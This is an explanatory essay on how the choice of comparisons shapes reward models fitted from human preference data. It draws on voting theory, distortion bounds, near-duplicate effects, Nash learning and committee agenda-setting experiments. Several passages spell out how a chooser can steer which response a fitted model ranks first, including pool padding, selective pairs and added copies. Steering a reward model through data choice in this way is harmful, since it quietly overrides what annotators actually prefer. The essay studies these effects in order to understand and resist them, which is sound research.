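Suppose everybody prefers A to B, but two thirds of people prefer B to D, two thirds prefer D to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If annotators see only the last three pairs, the fitted reward model scores B 2.08 above A, the sum of three gaps of 0.69. It ranks B first and A last, and predicts that B beats A 89% of the time, although nobody would choose B over A.

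Comparing A and B directly would help, but only if the developer did it often enough. If the other three pairs split the remaining comparisons equally, B stays on top until comparisons between A and B make up 10% of the total, at which point all four responses tie.

Drawing responses independently from a pool prevents this failure. Anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it, because they like A more than B. A therefore does at least as well as B against every third response and beats B when the two are compared, so its Borda score is always higher.

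### A majority winner that comes second

Independent draws don't protect a Condorcet winner, though. Take this population, whose preferences contain no majority cycle:

| Share of annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | A | B | C |
| 5% | A | C | B |
| 45% | B | C | A |

A beats B and C 55% of the time each, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C 95% of the time. The product rule fails here too, because a single set of scores that fit the A–B and B–C results would predict that A beats C about 96% of the time, rather than 55%.

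When the developer draws responses from a pool, the Borda scores of A and B are:

$$\text{Borda}(A)=0.50\,q_A+0.55\,q_B+0.55\,q_C$$

$$\text{Borda}(B)=0.45\,q_A+0.50\,q_B+0.95\,q_C$$

Subtracting the second from the first, and using the fact that the shares sum to one, leaves

$$\text{Borda}(A)-\text{Borda}(B)=0.05-0.45\,q_C$$

A therefore ranks first only while C makes up less than one ninth of the responses drawn, whatever the relative shares of A and B. C always ranks last, but a larger share of C puts B ahead of A because B easily beats C.

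With equal shares, the fitted scores are 1.33 for B, 0.89 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that B beats A 61% of the time, but B actually wins 45% of the time. A chooser who favours B can get this result just by keeping a third of the pool mediocre. A chooser who favours A would have to screen out nearly all responses like C, which might look like ordinary quality control.

Whether it is a mistake to rank B first depends on what the developer wants. A is the favourite of 55% but the last choice of 45%, while 95% rank B first or second. Halpern and colleagues observe that Borda scoring rewards this kind of broad acceptability, which some developers may want. But whether B, the compromise, ranks first depends on how many poor responses are in the pool, which has nothing to do with how people feel about A and B.

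The same equations show how to steer a fit through small changes in comparison frequencies. Showing annotators a pair slightly more often raises the score of whichever response wins that pair more often than the model currently predicts, and lowers the other's. When each pair gets an equal share of the comparisons, the model predicts that A will beat C 71% of the time, but A actually wins 55%. More A–C comparisons would therefore lower A's score, even though A wins most of them. More A–B comparisons would raise it, because A wins 55% of those and the model predicts only 39%.

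Xing gives a similar example with a different cause. Annotators think A is better than B and B is better than C, but they notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the differences in the other two pairs. The majority picks the better response in every pair. If annotators see the three pairs equally often, the fitted reward model still ranks B first. In practice, this case would be hard to tell from real disagreement because the comparison records could be identical.

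### What the chooser cannot do

The balance between predicted and actual wins also limits what the chooser can do. A response that loses by majority to everything annotators compare it with can't come first in the fit, however often annotators see each pair. If it had the top score, its predicted win rate against every other response would be at least 50%, so the model would predict that it wins at least half its comparisons. It actually wins fewer than half, so predicted and actual wins wouldn't match.

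By the same argument, a response that wins a majority against every response it is compared with can't finish last. This includes any Condorcet winner, and likewise a Condorcet loser can't finish first. But a Condorcet winner can still fall to second-to-last place in a long list if enough other responses do very well against poor ones.

The argument also applies to the group of responses that fill the top few places. Adding up their equations cancels the comparisons within the group, because one member's win is another's loss. The remaining terms imply that the group must win at least half of its comparisons with the responses below it, counting each pair as often as annotators saw it. So the chooser can't fill the top three places with three responses that each lose to everything outside the group.

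These limits apply only to comparisons that annotators make. In the four-response example, everyone preferred A to B, but A still came last because it was compared only with C and lost.

A developer who draws both responses independently from a pool faces a stricter limit. They can make a response win only if no mixture of the others, meaning a random choice among them with fixed probabilities, does strictly better against every comparator. If such a mixture exists, its average win rate is higher than the response's against any pool. At least one member of the mixture must then have a higher Borda score, so the response can't come first. Conversely, if no such mixture exists, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that some weighting of the comparators gives the response a Borda score at least as high as any other's.

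In the last example, C fails this test because A alone does better than C against all three responses. B passes because no other response comes near its 95% against C.

Sometimes only a mixture rules a response out. Add a response D to the original three-group cycle, and suppose it beats A with 55% but gets only 40% against B and 40% against C. No single rival does better than D against everything. But a mixture of 30% A, 10% B and 60% C does:

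| Comparator | Win rate of D | Win rate of the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 55% | 58% |
| B | 40% | 45% |
| C | 40% | 47% |
| D | 50% | 56% |

So no pool can make D win. A chooser who picks individual pairs can make D win by having annotators compare only D with A, A with B, and B with C. D then scores 0.20 above A, and A scores above B and C. Choosing individual pairs therefore gives more power than choosing how often each response appears.

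### When responses share parameters

So far, every response has had its own free score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, using parameters that all responses share. It can therefore score responses that no annotator has seen, but changing one response's score also changes others. With free scores and independent draws, comparison frequencies could not reverse a unanimous preference, but they may be able to when the scores are linked.

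Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove this for linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Their example is easier to follow if the two features have names, say detail and politeness. Two thirds of annotators value both equally. The other third dislike detail and don't care about politeness. Three of the responses are:

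| Response | Detail | Politeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks A over B over C, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Each pair splits two to one. Because all three splits are the same, the best fit spaces the scores evenly, with a gap of about 0.47 between A and B and between B and C. A and B differ only in detail, so detail must have a weight of 0.47. B has one more unit of detail than C, which accounts for the whole gap between them, so politeness gets a weight of zero.

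Each response now gets a near-copy. The copy of C is very slightly less detailed than C, and its gain in politeness is twice its loss of detail. Everyone prefers the copy, the majority because the gain in politeness outweighs the loss of detail and the minority because it has less detail. But the reward model has learned to score responses higher for detail and not for politeness, so it scores the original C above the copy.

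The failure occurs even though annotators compare all fifteen pairs of the six responses equally often. Twelve of those pairs involve large differences on which the groups disagree, and these pairs determine the weights. The unanimous pair is only one comparison out of fifteen, and its two responses are almost identical, so ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates this example with up to 2,000 comparisons per pair. With 2,000 per pair, the linear fit reversed the unanimous preference in all thirty runs.

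If the developer asked about C and its copy often enough, the weights would shift until the unanimous preference prevailed. Halving the difference between the two responses roughly doubles how often annotators must compare them. Whoever chooses the comparisons can also sample large, contested differences so often that they outweigh a preference everyone shares.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe the model as having a limited budget for separating scores. Comparisons that involve the same mix of feature differences take up more of this budget, as do comparisons between responses whose features are far apart. In their simplest example, a linear model could perfectly reproduce the preferences of the only voter. But when the overall size of the weights is capped, the fitted model gets one of three comparisons wrong, because the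 responses in the other two differ almost entirely in a feature that matters little to the voter.

Unanimity can also fail in larger models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial reward models of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. These are existence proofs, in which the dataset that causes the failure grows with the model. They don't show how often the failure occurs in a large network whose developers train every layer. Thousands of annotators also rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a response can be better on every one.

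They also find that unanimity is restored for linear models if the differences between compared responses point in every direction equally often and all have the same length, and at least two voters have different preferences. Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling the feature differences before fitting. Covering every direction evenly would be much harder, because a language model's responses to a prompt tend to vary a lot in some ways and hardly at all in others.

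## How much harm a bad choice of comparisons can do, and which rules resist it

Putting the wrong response first does little harm if it is nearly as good as the right one. To measure the harm, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person has a utility from 0 to 1 for every response, representing how satisfied they would be with it. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any model could reach divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, calculated for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

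Annotators in this framework sometimes pick the response they like less. A person with utilities $u_x$ and $u_y$ picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u_x-u_y)}}$$

where $\beta$ describes how sharply choices follow utilities. (It is unrelated to the penalty strength, which researchers often write with the same letter.) At $\beta=0$ everyone is flipping a coin. Gölz and colleagues suggest a value of about 4.6, at which someone who gets utility 1 from one response and 0 from another picks the worse one 1% of the time. Each person then fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but a mixed population usually doesn't.

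### A loss that nobody can prevent

Some of the loss occurs no matter who chooses the comparisons. Suppose 19% of people get utility 1 from response A and 0 from any other response, while the remaining 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. At $\beta=4.6$, the 19% almost always pick A, while the 81% often pick it by mistake because their preference for the alternative is slight. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50–50. The win rates therefore don't show that A's average utility is 0.19 and every other response's is 0.08.

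If each person answers only one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.34 at $\beta=4.6$. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a related result for just two annotators and two responses. Even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the average of the annotators' utilities.

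### What the chooser can add

Standard reward learning can do much worse than this minimum, depending on who controls what. The table gives Gölz and colleagues' results for large $\beta$. Nash learning is an alternative method, explained below.

| Situation | Distortion of standard reward learning | Distortion of Nash learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both responses drawn independently from a pool, and the model can change freely | Between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ | About $\beta/2$ |
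| The model must also stay close to its starting point | At least exponential in $\beta$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| The two responses in a pair are not drawn independently | Unlimited | About $\beta/2$ |

The upper limit in the first row holds for every possible pool and is the square of the unavoidable loss, or about 5.5 at $\beta=4.6$. So a chooser who controls only how often each response appears can change the winner, but the new winner's average utility will be at least 18% of the best response's, which is a weak guarantee.

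The guarantee disappears once the developer limits how far the model can move from its starting point, as developers normally do. Gölz and colleagues' example has three responses and a small minority with unusual tastes. Here is a version with $\beta=4.6$ and a minority of 4%:

| Response | Utility for the 4% | Utility for the 96% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
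| C | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |

A beats B 70% of the time, and C easily beats both. But B beats C slightly more often than A does, 4.9% of the time compared with 4.6%. The minority nearly always picks B over C, whereas the majority likes A only mildly and rarely picks it over C.

Now suppose C makes up 99% of the pool. Almost every comparison involving A or B is then against C, so B's slightly better record against C outweighs its heavy loss to A, and the reward model scores B above A. This would do no harm if the trained model could write C, which has the highest score. But suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and C almost never. If the developer allows only a limited change, the trained model can't learn to write C often enough to matter, so it learns to write B instead of A. Average utility is then 0.04, when it could have been 0.21.

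As $\beta$ rises, the minority needed to put B ahead shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\beta}$, and B's average utility shrinks with it, while A's falls only as $1/\beta$. With the smallest minority that works, A's average utility is about 6 times B's at $\beta=4.6$ and about 640 times B's at $\beta=10$. However, someone with a $\beta$ of 10 would pick a worthless response over a perfect one only about once in 22,000 comparisons, and real annotators surely make more mistakes than that. The ratio also overstates the damage, since A and B are both poor compared with C.

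The unlimited loss in the last row of the table comes from a long chain of responses, with three equal groups of annotators. The first response gives everyone a utility of one third. Each later response cuts to zero the utility of the group that liked the previous response most, and raises each of the other two groups' utilities by somewhat less than half of what that group lost. Two groups gain and one loses, so each new response wins a narrow majority of comparisons with the previous one, but average utility falls.

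At $\beta=4.6$, the second response in the chain beats the first 51% of the time. By the seventh, average utility has dropped from 0.33 to 0.21. If annotators nearly always compare neighbours in the chain, the reward model ranks the last response first. The first response would beat the seventh 62% of the time, but annotators compare those two too rarely to affect the ranking. McKelvey's agenda setter moves policy away from the centre in much the same way. The chain does damage slowly, though, since a tenfold loss takes more than 200 responses.

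### Near-duplicates

A chooser can also make C dominate the comparisons without setting how often each response is drawn. In the full proof of the exponential result, Gölz and colleagues draw every response equally often but replace C with many interchangeable copies, about 400 at $\beta=4.6$.

Near-copies are common in preference data even when nobody adds them on purpose. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings, so the number of versions of each answer depends partly on how the developer sampled and filtered responses.

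These copies affect a fitted reward model because it ranks responses by Borda score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a simple example in which five people rank colours. Two of them prefer red to green and green to blue, and the other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Suppose everyone judges every pair, and add shades so similar that people split evenly between them:

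| Colours compared | Votes for red | Votes for each blue | First |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, blue, green | 7 | 6 | Red |
| Red, four blues, green | 13 | 13.5 | Blue |
| Red, four blues, two greens | 18 | 16.5 | Red |

Everyone's preferences stay the same from row to row. Red gains two votes from each extra blue, while every other blue gains two and a half, because a blue does better against another blue than red does. Red gains five votes from each extra green, while each blue gains only three. A chooser can therefore help red by adding greens or help blue by adding blues.

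Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how unusual it is. A response's weight is the probability that, of all the candidates, it is the closest to a random point in the space of possible responses. Four nearly identical blues would therefore share the weight that one blue would have had. Each pair's weight in the fit is the product of its two responses' weights. They prove that adding a near-copy barely changes the scores under this method, provided that each annotator's utilities vary smoothly across the space and annotators have judged every pair at least once.

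They also tested the method with language models as annotators, which judged answers to a single prompt with and without extra near-copies. The copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one.

The method needs a measure of similarity, and whoever picks that measure gains some of the power that the chooser loses. For text, a common choice is the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers a model uses to represent meaning. In the colour example, red comes first if green's region covers more than a fifth of the space, and blue comes first if it covers less. So the winner could depend on whether the embedding spreads greenish colours out or packs them together. Halpern and colleagues make the more general point that developers no longer have to detect duplicates, but do have to decide which responses count as close.

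### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning reduces the effect of comparison frequencies by replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. It can store a separate win rate for each pair. If annotators prefer A to B two thirds of the time, the best prediction for that pair is two thirds, whether they compared the two a hundred times or a million. Munos and colleagues therefore describe a preference model as essentially independent of the distribution of responses it learned from.

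The second step is to choose what the language model should write. Suppose two players each name a response, and a random annotator decides who wins. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing responses at random that wins at least half the time, whatever the other player does. In the three-group cycle, the lottery picks A, B and C each a third of the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so in the colour example it picks blue however many greens the chooser adds. Nash learning applies the same idea to whole language models, to find one whose responses no allowed rival can beat more than half the time.

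The lottery also changes less abruptly than a reward model when annotators are almost evenly divided. In a cycle like the three-group one, a slight change in the groups' sizes can change which response the reward model ranks first. A language model trained hard on those scores would then switch almost entirely from one response to another. Munos and colleagues show that the lottery's probabilities would shift only slightly.

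Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, about 2.34 at $\beta=4.6$, even when the developer limits how far the model can move. Distortion is then measured against the best model within the same limit. The Nash model must win at least half its comparisons against that best model, which it couldn't do if its average utility were too far below that model's. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning would mostly write A because A beats B in direct comparisons, however rare those comparisons are. In the long chain, it would also take account of the first response's win over the seventh.

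This protection assumes that the developer knows every win rate. With limited data, rare pairs remain a problem. Under Gölz and colleagues' error bound, if the rarest response appears half as often, the developer needs about four times as much data for the same accuracy. A real preference model also shares parameters across pairs, so frequent pairs could probably distort its predictions for rare ones.

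If annotators never compare A with C, the model has to estimate A's win rate against C from other pairs, and that estimate can be wrong in the same way as a reward model's.

Nash learning gives no protection against a chooser who leaves out a response. With all three responses in the cycle, the lottery gives each a probability of one third. Without A, B beats C and gets all the probability. Without B, C beats A and gets it all, and without C, A beats B and does the same. The chooser can therefore make any of the three win, even if the remaining win rates are known exactly. This is similar to the school board leaving $100 million off the ballot.

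Exact copies make no difference to the lottery, and near-copies cause only a minor problem. If a rewording of A beats the original 51% of the time and does as well as A against everything else, it takes over A's entire share. The model would then always use the new wording when it gave that answer, but it would give the answer no more often than before.

### Majority-vote labels

A simpler safeguard is to keep the reward model but record only the majority's choice for each pair. If every pair has one such record, the fitted model ranks responses by how many others they beat. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule.

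With majority labels, a Condorcet winner wins every record it appears in, so it comes first. This holds even if some pairs appear more often than others, as long as every pair appears. In the population where A beat both B and C 55% of the time but lost first place because B did so well against C, majority labels would return A to first place, whatever the share of C.

When preferences form a cycle, the chooser can still affect which response comes first. The three responses in the original cycle have one win each, so they tie. If the C–A record counts half as much as the others, A comes first. If the chooser adds an exact copy of C, B comes first, because B now has two wins while each C has only one win and a tie. As with Nash learning, the chooser can also leave out a response.

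The label for each pair also has to match what most of the population prefers. If 55% of the population prefers A to B and three random annotators vote, B will win about 43% of the time. A developer would need many annotators per pair to get the full protection, which is expensive.

### The defence of standard practice

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why standard reward learning works so well in practice if it violates so many voting principles. They answer that developers usually pay only one labeler to judge each comparison, so the data for each pair favors only one option, as it would with a majority label. They prove that when exactly one labeler judges each pair, the fitted model ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one.

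The theorem's guarantee concerns the Condorcet winner of the recorded answers, which can differ from the population's. In the earlier example, A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. If a different random annotator judges each pair, A wins both its comparisons in only 30% of datasets, while B wins both of its comparisons in 43%. About a quarter of datasets contain a cycle. A reward model that learns from thousands of similar prompts probably averages such answers, which would bring back something close to the Borda ranking.

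The assumption also removes most of the chooser's power, because it requires every pair to appear exactly once. A full ranking of four to nine responses, like the ones OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, meets this condition, but a dataset in which an algorithm picks a few pairs from a large pool does not. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour a "largely incidental" by-product of keeping labeling costs down, and recommend majority labels if developers start collecting several judgments per pair.

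Cycles may also be common. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that even with three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the same line of work and calls reward-based alignment "statistically fragile". But a cycle among many responses needn't include the best ones, so it may do little harm.

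A different defence keeps average utility as the measure. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the starting model writes. (Haghtalab is an author of both distortion papers.) The mismatch is extreme in the example with A, B and C, where C makes up 99% of the pool but the starting model almost never writes it.

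Oko and colleagues study a version of reward learning that clips the rewards. In a representative case, they find that distortion grows roughly as $\beta$ times $B$, where $B$ is a cap on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model's output. The logarithm greatly reduces the effect of a large mismatch. If C fills 99% of the pool and the starting model writes it once in a million responses, the ratio is 990,000 but its logarithm is only about 14. When the two distributions match, distortion is proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

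This is the stronger of the two defences, because developers can act on it by having annotators compare responses from the model they are about to train. Many already prefer to do this. Developers who use responses from other models, as the Olmo 3 team did, have less protection.

Matching the distributions is probably not enough if someone also chooses the pairs. In the long chain, nearly every response appears equally often in the comparisons, and the starting model can write them all equally often too. Despite this close match, the loss has no limit, because annotators almost always compare neighbours. The reassuring result therefore seems to depend on drawing the two responses in each pair independently, which an algorithm designed to select informative pairs does not do.

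## Experiments with committees and controlled agendas

Proofs about agenda setters depend on assumptions about how people vote, and experimenters can test those assumptions by paying people to sit on committees. One early study, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978), began outside the laboratory, with a vote at a large flying club that Plott and Levine both belonged to. The club had to decide how many aircraft to have and of which types.

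### Six planes or seven

Earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still held strong, conflicting opinions. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda.

A committee can't compare a few hundred fleets two at a time in a meeting, so Plott and Levine's theory deals with votes between sets of options. For example, a vote on whether to have six planes or seven eliminates every fleet of the losing size at once. Such votes give the agenda setter a power she doesn't have when each vote is between two single options. Suppose three fleets are left. A has six basic planes, B has seven mid-priced ones and C has six luxurious ones.

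| Share of members | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 25% | B | A | C |
| 35% | C | B | A |

B beats A with 60% of the vote and C with 65%, so it is the Condorcet winner, and sincere voters would choose it in any sequence of two-way votes. But suppose the setter first asks whether the club wants six planes or seven. If members vote for the side that includes their favourite, 75% choose six, which eliminates B. A then beats C with 65%.

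Whether the agenda works depends on how members compare sets of fleets. If they try to avoid the fleet they like least, everyone chooses seven planes and B wins. B also wins if members look ahead, because they can see that choosing six planes would lead to A. Plott and Levine allowed for this uncertainty by modeling each member's choice of rule as random.

They concluded from laboratory votes that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental", and that within some range of circumstances a setter can apparently control a group's decision through the agenda alone. They did not know how wide that range was or exactly which principles the influence depended on. The club's vote is weak evidence because it happened once and nobody could rerun the meeting with a different agenda, so the argument depends on the laboratory votes.

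### Steering ten people through two subcommittees

Almost forty years later, Plott and Merlob (2017) tried a more elaborate design in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*. They asked groups of ten students to choose one of fifteen options, labelled A to O. Each student saw a private list of payments, one for each option, so the experimenters knew everyone's preferences exactly. Students earned $51 on average and could not talk to each other.

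The experimenters picked a target option and divided the students and the options between two subcommittees. Each subcommittee chose one of its options by majority vote, and then all ten students chose between the two winners. The target was never A, the Condorcet winner for the whole group, so the group should have rejected the target each time.

In one arrangement the target was B. The first subcommittee's options included B, and five of its members would choose it. The second subcommittee's options included A, but most of its members preferred G. All ten students then had to choose between B and G, and most preferred B.

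The groups chose the target in 27 of 30 decisions, when a random pick would have hit it about twice. A won only once.

In a second version, each subcommittee had a chair, and only the chair could second a proposal. The experimenters aimed for one chair's favourite option and got it in 10 of 30 decisions, close to the 12 they expected. A chair could block options she disliked but couldn't make the others accept her favourite, so several options could survive.

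Students voted for the option that paid them more 94.5% of the time. Most of the exceptions were votes to keep the starting option, which everyone liked least, and none of those votes prevented a change.

The students had trouble recognising how they had been steered. After the sessions without chairs, which steered them far more reliably, 80% thought the results accurately reflected the group's preferences and 55% thought the process was fair. After the sessions with chairs, in which one person had visible power, those figures were only 25% and 15%.

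This design doesn't isolate the agenda's effect, because the experimenters also chose who voted on each set of options. In preference data, the equivalent would be a developer sending certain comparisons only to certain annotators. The experimenters also assigned the voters' preferences, so they never had to guess them.

### Committees that nobody steers

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) found that committees without a setter mostly don't wander, even if majorities can lead almost anywhere. *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey, 2005) describes the experiment, which ran 65 committees of five people. A grid on a blackboard represented the possible policies, and each member earned more if the final policy was near their own point. The meeting began at a policy that paid everyone badly. Any member could propose another point, a majority vote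 decided whether to move there, and a majority could end the meeting at any time.

In two versions, Fiorina and Plott arranged the members' points so that one policy was unbeaten. Few committees chose exactly that policy, but most ended nearby, and the theory that they would choose it predicted the results better than any other of the 16 theories they compared. In a third version, Fiorina and Plott moved one member's point slightly, which left no unbeaten policy, but the committees still ended in much the same area.

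Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, repeated the experiment on computers and measured how far committees ended from the unbeaten policy. Committees started about 167 units away and ended 7.7 units away on average. When the researchers moved the central member's point by 15 units, which left no unbeaten policy, committees ended 16.1 units from where the unbeaten policy had been. Each of these two groups had only eight committees.

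These results are evidence against the idea that majority rule is chaotic in practice, but they are weak evidence about a setter's power. McKelvey's chain of votes needs someone to choose each proposal with the final policy in mind, whereas in these committees any member could make proposals. The change to the members' points was also small. The yolk was presumably small too, and if so, even a skilled setter could not have moved the policy far in the 11 or so votes these committees held.

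The clustering may also fade when committees decide repeatedly. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Jan Sauermann used two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements but had each committee make many decisions with the same preferences. Results moved away from the unbeaten policy as the experiment went on. As in the earlier work, whether an unbeaten policy existed made no noticeable difference.

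### The power to stop

Even when no one controls the agenda, a committee needs a rule for when to stop voting, and that rule can determine the result. Earlier experimenters ended meetings as soon as one policy had beaten five others. Fiorina and Plott calculated that this rule would have changed the outcome in 17 of their first 40 committees, assuming members had behaved the same way.

Dougherty and colleagues tested what happens when one member controls the ending. They gave this power to the member whose preferred policy was furthest from the unbeaten policy, and avoided calling this person a chair so that the others wouldn't defer. All members took turns making proposals in a random order.

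| | Majority ends the voting | One member ends the voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance from the unbeaten policy | 7.7 | 52.7 |
| Average distance from that member's own point | 134.9 | 80.0 |
| Average number of rounds | 7.8 | 32 |

The power to stop moved the result a good part of the way toward the member who held it, even though that member had no control over the proposals. Holding out longer didn't help. One committee went through 98 rounds. In another, the member with the power to stop got a policy she liked in the first round but kept going in the hope of something better. The others moved the policy back toward the centre in the next round, and she did not recover the loss in 60 rounds.

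A third group of committees had a fixed time limit of 15 minutes. In theory, the first proposer should wait until time has almost run out and then offer their favourite point, which a majority would prefer to the bad starting policy. Only one of the 17 first proposers tried this. The offer would have paid three of the other members more than the starting policy, but two of the three voted against it, and it failed. One of them called the idea of letting the proposer win "utterly repulsive to me". The refusal may have cost as little as 58 cents, so it doesn't show that people would turn down a large gain for the same reason.

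### One member with the right to propose

A chair who controls the proposals has a more direct kind of power. In a 1982 experiment that Palfrey describes, Kormendi and Plott gave one of five members the right to block any proposal. The other members had the same preferences as in one of Fiorina and Plott's versions with an unbeaten policy. In theory, the committee can get stuck at any policy on the line between the unbeaten policy and the chair's own favourite, because a majority won't vote to move closer to the chair's favourite and the chair will block any move back. The policies the committees chose were close to that line.

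Romer and Rosenthal's school board had more power, since voters had to accept its single proposal or live with the default. Eavey and Miller tested this arrangement in the laboratory in 1984 and found little support for the prediction that the setter would choose the proposal it liked best among those the voters would accept. Setters usually offered the others more than they needed to, as if the school board had asked for perhaps $130 million when it could have got $160 million.

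In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers most often offer half, and on average they keep about 60%. Palfrey reports a similar pattern in larger groups that bargain over how to divide money. Proposers get more than other members but less than the theory predicts, and groups sometimes reject the first offer. Generosity and fear of rejection are two possible explanations for why proposers don't take more.

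Fairness can even outweigh majority preference. In another experiment, Eavey and Miller offered three-person committees a choice between the option the theory predicted and one that gave something to everybody. Eight of the ten committees chose the fair option. The sample is small, but in earlier experiments of this kind the predicted option was also the fair one, so the results could not show whether the theory or fairness explained the choice.

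None of these designs fully tests Ali and colleagues' model, in which the setter makes several proposals before a known deadline. Kormendi and Plott's policies also had only two dimensions, while the model's most striking results require at least three.

### Do voters learn to look ahead?

Agenda setters lose some of their power if the agenda is announced and voters can work out where each vote leads. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, gave committees a fixed sequence of two-way votes. At first, members voted for the option they liked better at each stage, but more of them voted strategically as they gained experience.

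Eckel and Holt also compared two changes that might lead people to vote strategically sooner. One was telling everyone how many voters held each set of preferences, which a person would need to know to reason backwards from the last vote. The other was keeping preferences the same from one meeting to the next, and this was more likely to produce strategic voting. People seem to have learned more from seeing the agenda produce an outcome they didn't want, and then facing it again, than from calculation.

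Since a setter needs to know which kind of voter she faces, a committee that is still learning may be the hardest to control.

Another laboratory study, *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, used a simplified agenda and also found that strategic voting was far from universal. But people do look ahead when the consequences are easy to see. Palfrey describes a 1991 experiment by Herzberg and Wilson in which every member paid a fixed cost each time the committee changed its policy. Members sometimes voted against a change that would have benefited them, apparently because they feared it would lead to further changes and costs. A few committees never changed the bad policy they started with.

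Plott and Merlob's students almost always voted sincerely, perhaps because the experimenters kept changing the students' preferences and the options before each subcommittee. These changes made it hard for a student who lost out in one round to apply the lesson in the next.

Besides using foresight, members can defend themselves by punishing a chair who abuses the agenda. In *Agenda Setting and Reciprocal Vote Trading*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) had committees vote on several separate bills in an order chosen by the chair. The order shouldn't matter if voters are selfish, since each bill passes or fails on its own merits. It matters if members return favours, because a member whose own bill has already passed may not support anyone else's. This gives the chair new ways to manipulate the result. But members who return favours may also treat a manipulative chair worse than the others, which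 can stop the manipulation.

### People who see one comparison at a time

None of these experiments involved annotators, so we can only infer what they suggest about preference data. Annotators should be even more sincere than the committee members, because they rarely know which other comparisons are planned. Eckel and Holt's voters also had a financial stake in the result and met the same situation repeatedly. Someone who judges two chatbot responses usually earns nothing extra if a particular response wins and never sees which one won, so they have little reason to answer strategically and no feedback to learn from.

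Annotators are also unlikely to punish whoever chooses the comparisons. People in these experiments turned against a member who visibly held power, but they mostly accepted an arrangement that steered them when no member visibly did. An annotator sees even less of the arrangement than Plott and Merlob's students did. Foresight and resentment, which most often held agenda setters back in the laboratory, are therefore probably weak or absent when people label preference data.

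A chooser may not be able to match the 27 hits out of 30. Plott and Merlob knew every student's ranking of fifteen fixed options, whereas a developer usually learns what annotators prefer only by asking them. Fitting a reward model also involves no final vote that decides the outcome. The committee experiments therefore support the assumption that annotators answer each question at face value, but they can't show how much a chooser could change a fitted model.

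## Experiments with algorithms that choose which comparisons to ask

Every answer from an annotator takes time or money to collect, so some developers use active query selection, in which an algorithm chooses the questions whose answers should improve the reward model most.

The algorithm repeatedly generates candidate responses, scores the possible pairs, sends the highest-scoring pairs to annotators, and refits the reward model to all the answers so far. Refitting changes the scores of the remaining pairs, so an early answer can affect which pairs annotators see later.

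Christiano and colleagues ran this loop in 2017 with three reward predictors, each trained on its own random resample of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as people would judge and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

### Ways to score a question

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives a formula for this kind of disagreement. If a share $q$ of the models predicts that the first option will win, the pair's score is $q(1-q)$. The score is highest when the models split evenly and zero when they all agree. With three models, the score can only be 0 or 2/9, so many pairs tie. Christiano and colleagues called their version a "crude approximation".

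Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. If half the candidate reward models give A a 90% chance of beating B and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50%, so the answer carries one bit of uncertainty. Each model's own prediction carries only 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits are the expected gain. If every model gave A a 50% chance, the gain would be zero, because neither answer would favour one model over another.

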